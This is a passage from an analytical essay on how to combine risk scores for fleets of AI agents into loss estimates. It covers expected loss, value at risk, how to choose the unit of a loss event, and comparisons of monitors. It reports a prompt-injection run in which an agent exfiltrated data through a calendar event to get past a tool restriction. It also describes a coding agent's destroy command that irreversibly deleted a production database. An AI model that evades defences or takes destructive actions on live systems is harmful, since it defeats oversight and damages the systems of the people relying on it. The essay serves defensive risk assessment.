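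Another defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email. The attack success rate, as measured by the benchmark, fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted this run as safe because it checked only for an email. The run was rated level 4 on the severity scale because the program that assigned the levels looked for the attacker's address in every tool that could change something.

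Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade 188 runs from a plain description of the agent's steps. Their grades agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. But all three gave every level-6 chain a 4. Their grades reflected the worst single action but not the escalation from one step to the next. An organisation that relies on language models to score agents' actions could miss escalation in the same way, and high agreement between the models would not reveal the error.

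The scale is still ordinal, and it comes from one simulated office and one type of attack. Its counts also can't be used directly as frequencies, because every run included an attack, whereas a deployed agent may be attacked in one task in a thousand or one in a million. To estimate loss from the table, an assessor would need to know how often attacks occur in real use and how much loss an outcome at each level causes.

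## Summing, averaging and taking the maximum when every score is exact

Suppose an assessor had the figures that ordinal ratings lack. For each of a fleet's n actions, the assessor knows the probability pᵢ that the action causes a loss and the size xᵢ of that loss in dollars. The score is their product:

sᵢ = pᵢ × xᵢ.

If an action can go wrong in several ways, its score is the sum of one such product for each way, as it would be in a complete version of the formula in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. No real fleet has exact scores, but assuming them separates errors in the scores from flaws in the rule for combining them. If a rule misses a catastrophe even when every score is exact, better scoring cannot fix the rule.

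### The sum is the expected loss

An exact score is the expected loss from one action. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 error, for example, gives a score of $0.05. Adding up the scores gives the expected loss of the whole fleet:

E[L] = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n.

This follows from linearity of expectation. In a spreadsheet of losses with a row for every way the year could turn out and a column for every action, the average of the row totals equals the sum of the column averages. This holds whether or not losses from different actions tend to fall in the same row.

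The sum is therefore correct however strongly failures depend on one another, but for the same reason it contains no information about that dependence. Suppose a fleet takes 10 million actions a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 error. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 happen each year and cost about $500,000. If instead a shared fault makes every action fail in one year out of 10,000, and none fail in the other years, each action still has the same probability and loss, so the scores still add up to $500,000. But the company loses $5 billion in the year of the fault and nothing in the others. No other way of combining the scores could distinguish these two fleets either, because their scores are identical.

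### Solving the running case

Each action in the running case has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a $500 error and a 10⁻⁹ chance of a $50 million loss. Each possibility adds $0.05 to the action's score, for a total of $0.10. The scores of a year's 10 million actions add up to $1 million. Half of that comes from about 1,000 small errors, and half from a catastrophe that happens about once a century.

The two halves differ enormously in how much they vary from year to year. The number of rare, independent events in a year closely follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number λ. For a total loss L made up of such events, each with severity X, Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives

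E[L] = λ × E[X]

Var[L] = λ × E[X²].

The variance, Var[L], is the average squared distance from the expected loss. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a year's loss typically is from the expected loss. The small errors have λ = 1,000, so their standard deviation is √1,000 × $500, or about $16,000. The catastrophe has λ = 0.01, so its standard deviation is √0.01 × $50 million, or $5 million. The catastrophe contributes the same expected loss as the small errors but 100,000 times as much variance, because the formula squares the severity.

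The table compares the running case with two fleets that cannot have a catastrophe. One is otherwise identical, and the other makes twice as many $500 errors.

| Measure, per year | Running case | No catastrophe | No catastrophe, twice the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (sum of scores) | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Loss in a median year | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
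| Standard deviation | $5.0 million | $16,000 | $22,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $0.56 million | $0.54 million | $1.05 million |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | $50.5 million | $0.55 million | $1.07 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $50.5 million | $0.54 million | $1.06 million |

Removing the catastrophe halves the sum, so the sum does reflect it when scores are exact. But an assessor who sees only a total of $1 million cannot tell whether the fleet might lose $50 million in a day or just sends out many wrong refunds. Value at risk at 99% is even more misleading, because it ranks the fleet with twice the errors as the most dangerous of the three.

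Value at risk jumps between the 99% and 99.9% levels because of how likely a catastrophe is. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000, or 0.995%, just under the 1% chance of a larger loss that the company accepts at the 99% level. That leaves 0.005% for years in which small errors alone exceed the threshold, which puts the threshold at $0.56 million. At the 99.9% level, the company accepts only a 0.1% chance of a larger loss, so value at risk has to include the catastrophe, along with about $0.5 million of ordinary errors. Totals between roughly $0.6 million and $50 million practically never occur, so value at risk doesn't rise gradually between the two levels.

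A very small change can raise value at risk from $0.56 million to $50.5 million. Moving the level from 99% to 99.01% does this, and so does making the catastrophe 1% more likely at the 99% level, which adds only $5,000 to the expected loss. The open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) has a similar example, in which value at risk is 3 at the 95% level and 4 at 95.0001%.

Expected shortfall is much more stable. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that expected shortfall changes continuously with the level, even when the loss distribution has jumps. In the running case, raising the level from 99% to 99.01% increases expected shortfall only from $50.5 million to $50.8 million. The 99% figure follows from the catastrophe's $500,000 contribution to the expected loss, all of which falls in the worst 1% of years. Dividing by 1% gives $50 million, and ordinary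 errors add the other $0.5 million.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare, severe scenario with a frequent, mild one. They define it as the whole curve that shows how likely the damage is to exceed each amount. In the running case, the chance of losing more than $0.5 million in a year is about 50%. It falls to 1% at $1 million, is still 1% at $40 million, and drops to 0.005% at $60 million, a loss that would take two catastrophes. The curve shows the 1% chance of losing more than $40 million, which can't be seen from the expected loss of $1 million. Kaplan and Garrick add that when analysts are unsure of the probabilities, a single curve is not enough and they should draw a family of curves.

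At least one design for controlling agents already uses a tail measure for this reason. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that if a task has a small probability ε of an extreme cost C and otherwise costs almost nothing, its expected cost is about ε × C, which can look acceptable even when C does not. Their system adds up a safety cost for each step of a task and gives all the steps a shared budget. Before each step, it samples possible outcomes, takes a weighted average of the worst ones, with more weight on the costliest, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. With equal weights, this average would be the expected shortfall.

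In one test with Llama 3 70B, the system reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in outside data from 45.5% to about 14%. This drop doesn't show whether the most damaging failures became rarer. The system scores each step using rules and a language model's ratings, so it limits the tail of the score distribution, not the tail of dollar losses.

### What an average leaves out

The average score is the sum divided by the number of actions, so with exact scores it is the expected loss per action, which is $0.10 in the running case. An assessor can calculate the total expected loss from the average only if they also know the number of actions. At $0.10 per action, a fleet that takes 10,000 actions a year has an expected annual loss of $1,000, while one that takes a billion has an expected annual loss of $100 million.

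A limit on risk per session has the same weakness. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulate a customer-service agent whose riskiest actions go to a human reviewer. More review lowers the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, but not below about 0.00066 per session. That would satisfy a limit of one in 1,000, yet a million sessions a year would produce about 660 catastrophes. They conclude that for irreversible harm, the operator should make the dangerous action impossible instead of setting a tolerable probability for it.

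Harmless actions also lower the average. If the agents in the running case start making 10 million extra status checks a year, none of which can cause a loss, the average score falls from $0.10 to $0.05. Removing the catastrophe would lower it by the same amount. A manager could therefore meet a target for average risk by having the agents take more harmless actions.

The effect is worse on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose that all 10 million actions score 1, and that a change in permissions then raises 1,000 of them to 10. The mean becomes

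(9,999,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 10) / 10,000,000 = 1.0009.

Nobody would notice this on a dashboard, but if each of the 1,000 actions now has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss, together they add $50 million a year to the expected loss. An average of exact scores would rise from $0.10 to $5.10, because an exact score has no upper limit.

Averaging over a short window instead of a whole year reduces the dilution. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions as the agent works, smooths its estimates of slowly accumulating risk with both a plain average of recent steps and a moving average. The moving average multiplies its previous value by β and adds (1 − β) times the newest score. With β = 0.9, a single score of 1 after a long run of zeros raises it only to 0.1. Smoothing makes sense for weak evidence that builds up over many steps, as long as something else monitors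 single dangerous actions. *DreamGuard* does this with a separate score for actions that could cause harm immediately.

### The maximum

Taking the highest score avoids dilution, since adding harmless actions can't lower it, but it doesn't reflect how many risky actions the agent takes. In the running case every action has the same score, so the maximum is $0.10 whether the agent takes one action or 10 million. If the assessor takes the largest possible loss instead of the largest score, the result is $50 million whether one action a year could cause that loss or all of them could.

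In a long log, the maximum also stops changing. Suppose one action in 100,000 scores 10 out of 10. A session of 40 actions then has a 0.04% chance of containing a 10, so a session with one deserves attention. The whole fleet takes about 27,000 actions a day and logs a 10 on roughly one day in four. Over a year there are about 100 such actions, and the maximum is certain to be 10. It would still be 10 if the operator cut these actions by 90% or if they became ten times as common. The maximum therefore helps in choosing which sessions to inspect, but it is nearly useless as a yearly figure for a fleet.

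### The chance of at least one failure

Another common rule estimates the probability that at least one action fails:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n).

If failures are independent, multiplying each action's probability of going well gives the probability that they all go well. This rule accounts for the number of actions. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million actions have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

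The rule ignores severity, so an assessor has to apply it to one kind of failure at a time. For the catastrophe in the running case, it gives the 0.995% calculated above. For failures of any kind, it gives almost 100%, as it does for both fleets that cannot have a catastrophe. It also counts a year with one failure the same as a year with 1,000.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses this formula to combine the risk scores of an agent's steps into a session score, and offers a weighted average as an alternative. It proves that the formula's result is never below the largest single score and never above the sum. The true probability of at least one failure has the same limits, however the failures depend on one another. It equals the largest single probability if the other failures happen only when the most likely one does, and the sum if no two failures can happen together. For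 a million actions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from one in a million to 1, and the 63% figure comes from assuming that the failures are independent.

Independence is often a poor assumption within a session. Opoku and Banahene note that a bad search result can cause a bad tool call, which can cause a bad final answer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly warns that multiplying the success probabilities of successive steps can make a task look much riskier or much safer than it is. It keeps the figures for each step and doesn't prescribe one formula for combining them.

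Inexact step scores can also make the combined score misleading. In *ToolChain-CRC*, a step's score can be a quantity such as one minus the system's confidence in a search result. If each of 40 routine steps scores 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, even if such sessions almost never fail. *ToolChain-CRC* therefore compares the combined scores with the outcomes of past sessions and sets a threshold that keeps the rate of accepted failures below a target, on the assumption that future sessions resemble past ones. The score can then help decide which sessions to accept, but an assessor should not quote the 87% as a probability.

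### Multiplying an average likelihood by an average severity

Many organisations do not have a probability and a loss for every action, so they estimate an average likelihood and an average severity and multiply the two. This gives the wrong expected loss when likelihood and severity rise or fall together.

Suppose that half of a fleet's sessions have a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 loss, and the other half have a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected losses are $1 and $1,000, so the true mean is $500.50 per session. The average likelihood is 0.55% and the average severity is $50,500, and their product is only $277.75. The missing $222.75 is the covariance of likelihood and severity, which measures how far they move together:

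E[p × x] = E[p] × E[x] + Cov(p, x).

The product of the averages can also overstate the true mean. If the $1,000 loss is the more likely one, the true mean is $55, but the product is still $277.75.

Cox (2008), in an article separate from the critique of risk matrices, objects that the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence does not adjust for correlation between its three factors. US agencies used this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. A target may attract attackers precisely because an attack on it would do great damage, so threat and consequence may well rise together.

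Nagaraj and Lee develop a similar formula for agents. They start from the one banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover, times the amount owed. Their version for one session is

expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR.

PHA is the probability of a harmful action. If each of T consequential steps has a probability h of causing harm, the at-least-one rule gives PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T. SGH, the severity given harm, is the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the probability that someone detects the harm in time and repairs it. BR is the blast radius, such as the number of accounts the action can reach.

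In the formula, backups and better monitoring raise ψ, narrower permissions shrink the blast radius, and a human check after every few steps lowers T. With h = 0.004, for example, cutting T from 24 steps to 12 lowers PHA from 9.2% to 4.7%.

But an attacker who takes control of an agent can worsen all the factors at once, by making harmful actions more likely, interfering with detection and gaining access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of them. During an attack, h rose from 0.004 to 0.18 for financial harm, ψ fell from 0.85 to 0.25, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the average factors gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Sessions with an attack made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

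Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration, so the factor-of-2.1 error is not an estimate for any real fleet. But the product of the averages is always too low when all the factors rise together. An assessor can avoid most of the error by calculating the expected loss separately for attacked and ordinary sessions, then averaging the two results, weighted by how common each kind of session is.

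Even the correct mean gives little information about the worst sessions. In the simulation, value at risk for a single session was about $17,000 at the 99% level and $373,000, or 210 times the expected loss, at 99.9%. PHA counts a session with several harmful actions only once. At h = 0.18, a session of 12 steps has 2.2 harmful actions on average, but PHA is only 0.91. If each of these actions causes a separate loss, the formula underestimates the harm during an attack, when accuracy matters most.

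### What sums are good for

Computer security has long used the sum of exact scores, under the name annual loss expectancy. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* traces it to a 1979 guideline from the US National Bureau of Standards, which multiplied the cost of each harmful outcome by its yearly frequency and added up the results. American courts use a similar calculation to judge negligence. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury times its gravity. Soo Hoo criticises annual loss expectancy because it cannot distinguish frequent small losses, which an organisation may be able to tolerate, from rare catastrophic ones, and this criticism applies to the running case.

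For many decisions this doesn't matter. Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, explains the measure as a guide to how much a company should spend on a security problem, since protection shouldn't cost more than the problem does. Sums are convenient for this purpose because a manager can split the expected loss by team, tool or type of error, and the parts will add up to the total. This is not generally true of value at risk.

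Sums are most reliable when losses are numerous, limited in size and roughly independent. The $500 errors in the running case meet all three conditions. Their yearly total falls between about $469,000 and $531,000 in 95% of years, so a budget of $500,000 is a good forecast of what the company will pay.

The losses should also be reversible, or at least compensable with money. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a financial reserve works because a later payment can offset an earlier loss, but no payment can undo the leak of a dataset. They also argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between dollars, exposed customer records and breaches of regulation. An assessor who adds these together has to choose exchange rates anyway, and the total does not show which ones were used.

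Adding up arbitrary penalties does not have the same justification. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a method for choosing which tools an agent may use that assigns a penalty of 0 to a low-risk step, 1 to a medium-risk step and 4 to a high-risk step. The high-risk penalty is 4 so that one irreversible action outweighs two medium-risk ones. But five medium-risk steps add up to 5, more than the penalty for one irreversible deletion, so the method can select a short, dangerous route over a long, safer one.

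In practice the figures are not exact, and poor data can undermine the result. Soo Hoo applied a model based partly on annual loss expectancy to publicly available figures on computer crime and found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying. Soo Hoo called this conclusion very weak because many security experts thought the figures understated the extent and cost of such crime.

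The sum can show whether a control is worth its price, but it can miss differences in the risk of ruin. Suppose the company in the running case can spend $200,000 a year on a check that halves the number of $500 errors, or the same amount on separate backups that halve the chance of the catastrophe. Each would reduce the expected loss by $250,000 a year, so both are worth their price and they are equal by the sum. But if the company has only $10 million in reserves, the check leaves its yearly chance of ruin at about 1%, while the backups cut it to 0.5%.

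## Choosing what to count: actions, sessions or causes

The running case assumed that every harmful action is a separate loss event. Real logs aren't divided into loss events, so an analyst has to decide what to count as one before estimating how often losses happen or how large they are. The unit could be the harmful action, the session in which the harm occurred, or the underlying cause, such as a faulty file.

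Take the earlier example of a file with a wrong exchange rate, and suppose that such a file turns up once a year on average. Each time, agents send 300 wrong invoices across 30 sessions, and each invoice costs the company $1,000. If the analyst treats events as independent and their number as Poisson, the choice of unit changes the results:

| Unit | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Value at risk, 99% |
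|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 300 | $1,000 | $300,000 | $17,000 | $341,000 |
| Session | 30 | $10,000 | $300,000 | $55,000 | $430,000 |
| Cause | 1 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |

The expected loss is the same in every row, but only the last row describes this company, because its invoices go wrong together. It loses nothing in 37% of years and at least $600,000 in 26% of years. An analyst who counted invoices would expect a loss above $341,000 in only 1% of years.

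Actions are easy to count because the log already lists them. Causes are harder to count because someone has to investigate each loss, and a new deployment may have had only a few losses. Counting sessions preserves the order of an agent's steps, which can determine whether any harm occurs.

### Why order matters

An agent that reads a private file and then posts to a public page may leak the file. If it posts before reading the file, that post cannot contain anything from the file. A scorer that looks at each action in isolation gives the reading and the posting the same scores in either order. Any function that ignores the order of those scores, such as the sum, the average, the maximum or the at-least-one formula, therefore cannot rate the first sequence as more dangerous than the second.

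Making the function sensitive to order doesn't solve the problem. A moving average gives the most weight to the newest score, so it rates the leaking sequence higher if posting scores higher than reading, and lower if reading scores higher. In both cases, the rating doesn't depend on whether the agent had private data when it posted.

The scorer needs to know the state of the session: what data the agent holds, what permissions it has gained and which steps it has already taken. Write S for the state just before step t and h(aₜ, S) for the hazard, which is the probability that action aₜ causes a loss in that state, given that no loss has happened yet. Then

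P(at least one loss in the session) = 1 − Π (1 − h(aₜ, S)),

where the product runs over all the steps. This resembles the at-least-one formula but doesn't assume independence, because each hazard already takes the earlier steps into account. It is exact if the state records everything in the session's history that affects the next hazard.

For example, suppose that a support agent's post to a public forum has a 2% chance of leaking customer data if the agent has opened a customer's file, and no chance otherwise. A leak costs $100,000. Across the fleet, 1% of posts follow the opening of a file, so a scorer who sees only the post would give it an average score of 1% × 2% × $100,000 = $20. One session can then be scored both ways:

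| Step | Score of the action alone | Customer data already held? | Score given the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the help pages | $0 | No | $0 |
| Open a customer's file | $0 | No | $0 |
| Post an answer on the forum | $20 | Yes | $2,000 |
| Close the ticket | $0 | Yes | $0 |
| Total | $20 | | $2,000 |

If the agent posts before it opens the file, the isolated scores still add up to $20, but the correct total is $0. The $20 score is correct as an average, so adding it up over the whole fleet gives the right expected loss. But it doesn't show which sessions are dangerous, and it goes out of date when the agents' behavior changes. If a new feature makes agents open a customer's file before 10% of their posts, the true average rises to $200 per post while the isolated score stays at $20.

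Computer scientists studied rules of this kind long before AI agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. It did so using automata, which are abstract machines whose state changes as they read each step. Basin et al. (2012) give the example of access rules that depend on what a user has done before. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents, with rules that can refer to the preceding relevant event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held ever since some event. An operator could use them to allow a refund only if the agent has already looked up the same order.

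*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a session's state by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert the state into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. If an agent reads a sensitive file, the session becomes mild, and if it then makes an irreversible post, the session becomes violated. If the agent makes the post first, the session stays safe until it reads the file, then becomes critical. Nothing has leaked at that point, but the agent holds sensitive data and has shown that it can send things out, so its next post could leak the data.

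Some companies look for dangerous combinations in an agent's configuration instead. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment* follows the rule that "Combinations escalate; scores do not sum." It can rate an agent critical if the agent can read confidential data, takes in untrusted content and can send data to an untrusted destination, even if each ability alone would be rated low or medium. Because this method covers every order in which the agent might act, it works before the agent has done anything, but it doesn't estimate how often the harmful order occurs.

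### Judging steps and judging sessions

*MobileGrail* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that context matters. It tests a guardrail, a model that checks actions and can block them, for agents that operate phone apps. In each of 35 pairs of sessions, the agent took the same action once with the user's authorisation and once without. The guardrail handled a pair correctly only if it blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one. A version with a full record of the session handled 22 pairs correctly, while a version without the record of the task's context handled 7. Random guessing would get about 9.

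Dhodapkar and Pishori compared their state-based monitor with a language model that judged steps individually. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, which produced 357 sessions. They set aside 72 sessions for testing, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
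| Same model, shown the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| State-based monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence for the value of tracking state. The monitor and the violation labels use the same rules, which gave the monitor an advantage over a judge that had to determine for itself what was unsafe. The monitor also had access to the task type. Violations occurred in all 100 communication sessions and 80 of the 100 data-handling sessions, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling session, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97% of violations with a 12% false alarm rate. The more informative result is that showing the judge three recent actions raised false alarms more than detection, because extra history doesn't help much unless the judge can tell which parts matter.

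*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared many more monitors on 4,033 sessions from five existing test sets. It counted a violation as missed if the monitor hadn't intervened by the last step at which intervening could still prevent the harm.

| Monitor | What it judges | Violations missed | Safe sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether text is harmful | 47.0% | 19.1% |
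| AgentDoG | The whole session | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | The whole session | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| StepGuard | Each step, given the history | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe (larger version) | Each step, given the history | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Each step, given the history | 22.2% | 11.5% |

Llama Guard missed nearly half of the violations because many of them look harmless out of context. The session-level monitors missed few violations, but only by flagging most of the safe sessions too. These monitors differ in size and training as well as in the unit they judge, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in their results comes from the unit. Gu and colleagues also built StepSafe themselves.

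An assessor should convert such error rates before applying them to a different unit. Gu and colleagues count a session as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step. By that rule, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would flag about 33% of safe 40-step sessions if its errors were independent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1% rate even though the operator would have to review about a third of safe sessions.

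Models that recognise a bad session often fail to locate where it went wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sessions that averaged 24 steps and in which nobody attacked the agent. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at telling risky sessions from safe ones. Its score fell to 46 when it also had to find the risky steps, to within three steps, and name the general type of error, and to 36 when the error types were more specific. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest more caution about a model's explanation of a failure than about its judgement of whether the session was risky.

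Timing an intervention is also difficult. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,139 simulated sessions in which danger builds up gradually, and marked the first sign of risk and the point at which harm becomes irreversible. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, intervened between those points and named the correct risk in 41% of sessions. On average, the models intervened too early in 47% of sessions and too late in under 1%. Newer models may do better, but if an analyst counts alarms as loss events, premature alarms inflate the estimated frequency of losses.

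Sessions in most test sets are also much shorter than those in real work. *AgentDoG2* (2026) reports that earlier test sets average between 1.5 and 6.9 tool calls per session, while Anthropic's figures for Claude Code imply roughly 40 actions in a typical session. The earlier test sets contain few of the long sequences in which an early step makes a much later one dangerous.

### How a coding agent deleted a production database

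On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and gave more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev was setting up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform project as the school to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, but that file was still on an old laptop, so Terraform on the new laptop ran as if nothing existed yet.

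The table reconstructs the session. The scores are guesses at what a sensible scorer would have assigned beforehand from each action alone.

| Action | Likely score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Terraform to plan the changes | Low | It proposed about 100 new resources instead of five or six |
| Apply the plan | Medium | It created some duplicates before Grigorev stopped it |
| List the cloud resources | Low | Claude identified the duplicates |
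| Delete duplicates individually | High | Claude removed some of them |
| Unpack an archive from the old laptop | Low | The production state file replaced the new one |
| Tell Terraform to destroy everything it manages | High | It deleted the school's database, network and servers |

Unpacking the archive was the most important action, but it would have had one of the lowest scores. The destroy command would have removed only the duplicates if it had run before the archive was unpacked, but it ran afterwards and removed the school. A score for the command alone would have been the same in both cases, too high for the first and possibly too low for the second.

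A high score might have made the agent pause for approval, but that probably wouldn't have prevented the loss. Grigorev saw that Claude was about to run the destroy command and let it proceed because he thought the state file listed only the duplicates. According to Rootly's summary of the interview, "No single step looked like the whole disaster." Grigorev would have needed a warning that the production database was now on the list of things to delete.

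A monitor can give that warning only if its state includes the relevant fact. Under Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules, a session counts as violated only if the agent has accessed sensitive data and used the network. Those rules suit data leaks, but they don't track which systems a deletion would reach. An analyst who uses a state-based model should therefore list the main ways the fleet could cause harm and check that the state can represent the conditions for each.

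The six actions produced one loss event. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours, so the school lost a day of service and now pays about 10% more for its cloud account. Without that backup, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently. An analyst who entered only the actual loss in a loss database would underestimate how severe the same mistake could be next time.

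### Grouping losses by cause

Banks have had to decide whether thousands of small payments are separate losses or parts of one large loss. British banks sold many borrowers insurance on their loans without making clear that it was optional, and by October 2016 compensation had reached about £40 billion. Mitic (2017), in *Conduct Risk*, describes about 190,000 customer payments that were also grouped into 30 losses by the event that caused them. The capital requirement, a value at risk at the 99.9% level, was about £260 million using the individual payments and nearly £3,700 million using the grouped losses. Mitic, who worked at Santander UK, presents these figures as illustrations, not as the bank's own losses.

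Mitic considers the larger figure grossly inflated. Banks usually model the size of losses with a heavy-tailed distribution, which suits data with many small losses and a few large ones. Grouping removes the small losses and leaves only the tail. When a heavy-tailed distribution is fitted to the grouped data, large losses become the typical case and the model extrapolates to far larger ones, so it estimates "the tail of a tail". Mitic keeps the groups but fits a distribution with a very thin tail instead.

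One can also argue against grouping losses at all, because each customer's contract is the originating event. Without a contract, there would be no breach and no compensation. Mitic adds that a "root event" is poorly defined. If a bank introduces a product over several years and in many regions, an analyst could group the resulting losses by year, region, branch or sales team. Each choice gives a different number of events and probably a different capital figure.

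The case for grouping is that the payments weren't independent. A single sales practice can affect almost all the customers who bought a product, and a ruling against it can make all their claims payable. If 190,000 payments were independent, their number would typically vary by only about 0.2%. Each payment required both its own contract and the shared practice, but the practice makes some years much worse than others. The Basel rules accordingly had banks group losses by originating event.

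Mitic's objection shows that 30 large losses are a weak basis for extrapolation, but not that £260 million would be enough. An analyst can use both kinds of data by counting causes and estimating each event's size as the number of customers affected times the average payment. The 190,000 payments give a precise estimate of the average payment but much less information about how many customers the next bad practice might affect. In the invoice example, the corresponding unknown is how many invoices an agent sends before someone notices.

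### A rule for choosing the unit

For an estimate of yearly loss, two losses should count as one event if removing a single specific fault would have prevented both. The fault must be one that can be present one year and absent the next. A wrong exchange rate qualifies, but "the company uses agents" doesn't, because counting it would merge every loss into one event. The analyst doesn't need to find the only true cause. Fortune (2026) traced the DataTalks.Club loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, while Grigorev also blamed his reliance on the agent and the lack of protection against deletion. It counts as one loss whichever of these mattered most.

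Actions remain the right unit for deciding what to block, and sessions for estimating how often a sequence of steps leads to harm. To estimate yearly losses from sessions, the analyst merges harmful sessions that share a fault, even if different agents ran them. The analyst should write down the grouping rule before calculating any totals. In Mitic's example, the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of 14, so an analyst who saw the totals first would be strongly tempted to pick the rule that gave the most convenient result.

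Double counting can make recorded losses exceed the money actually lost. If the agents' log contains 300 wrong invoices at $1,000 each and the finance department separately records a $300,000 write-off for the same invoices, adding the two gives $600,000, twice the actual loss. Comparing the total with the company's accounts would reveal the error.

When one cause has been recorded as many unrelated events, the events usually cluster in time. An average of 300 wrong invoices a year is about 0.8 a day, so if the errors were independent, 300 in one day would be practically impossible. A simple check is to divide the variance of the daily counts by their mean. The result should be close to 1 for independent events that occur at a steady rate, but if all 300 invoices went out on one day, it is about 300. Identical amounts or a shared input file also suggest a single cause.

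Sessions are the wrong unit if splitting one task into two sessions changes the estimate even though the agent takes the same actions. An agent with a memory can also read a private file in one session and post its contents in another, so neither session looks harmful by itself. Grouping losses by cause can produce groups that are too broad. If the company corrects the supposed cause and similar losses continue at the same rate, the group probably contained several faults, and the analyst should split it.

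## Combining frequent small losses with rare severe ones

After deciding what counts as one loss event, an analyst estimates how many events will occur in a year and how large each will be. The loss distribution approach fits one probability distribution to the number of events and another to their size, then combines them into a distribution for the year's total loss. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) reports that nearly every bank with an internal model of operational risk used this approach. Unlike a sum of scores, the combined distribution covers ruinous years as well as ordinary ones. But banks needed to estimate the total loss exceeded in only one year in 1,000, which depends mostly on the largest losses, and they had data on very few of those.

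### Counting the events

The standard version of the approach assumes that the severities in the total L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N all follow the same distribution and are independent of each other and of the number of events, N. Opdyke notes that modellers widely regard the independence of N and the severities as unrealistic. Failures with a common cause can break the other assumptions too.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk*, explain why modellers treat frequency and severity separately. A growing bank will have more losses, while inflation and insurance terms change how much each loss costs. Similarly, doubling the traffic to a fleet of agents should roughly double the number of wrong refunds but not change their size, and lowering the refund limit should reduce only their size. An analyst who had fitted a single distribution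 to yearly totals could not adjust it for either change.

The usual choice for N is the Poisson distribution, with an average of λ events a year. An analyst who has recorded 200 events in two years estimates λ as 100. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is 10. Real counts often vary more than this, because a faulty software release or a wave of fraud can raise the rate for a whole year. The negative binomial distribution allows for such clustering with a second parameter r:

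Var[N] = λ + λ² / r.

With λ = 100 and r = 25, the variance is 500 and the standard deviation is 22. As r grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson.

A rising count may also mean that a company has become better at noticing losses. When the Basel Committee collected loss data from banks in 2008, it found that counts varied sharply in the first quarters after a bank began recording, so it calculated yearly rates only from periods when counts were stable. An operator who improves logging across a fleet of agents should expect the same effect, and a rise in the first few months doesn't by itself show that the agents have become worse.

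### How unequal bank losses are

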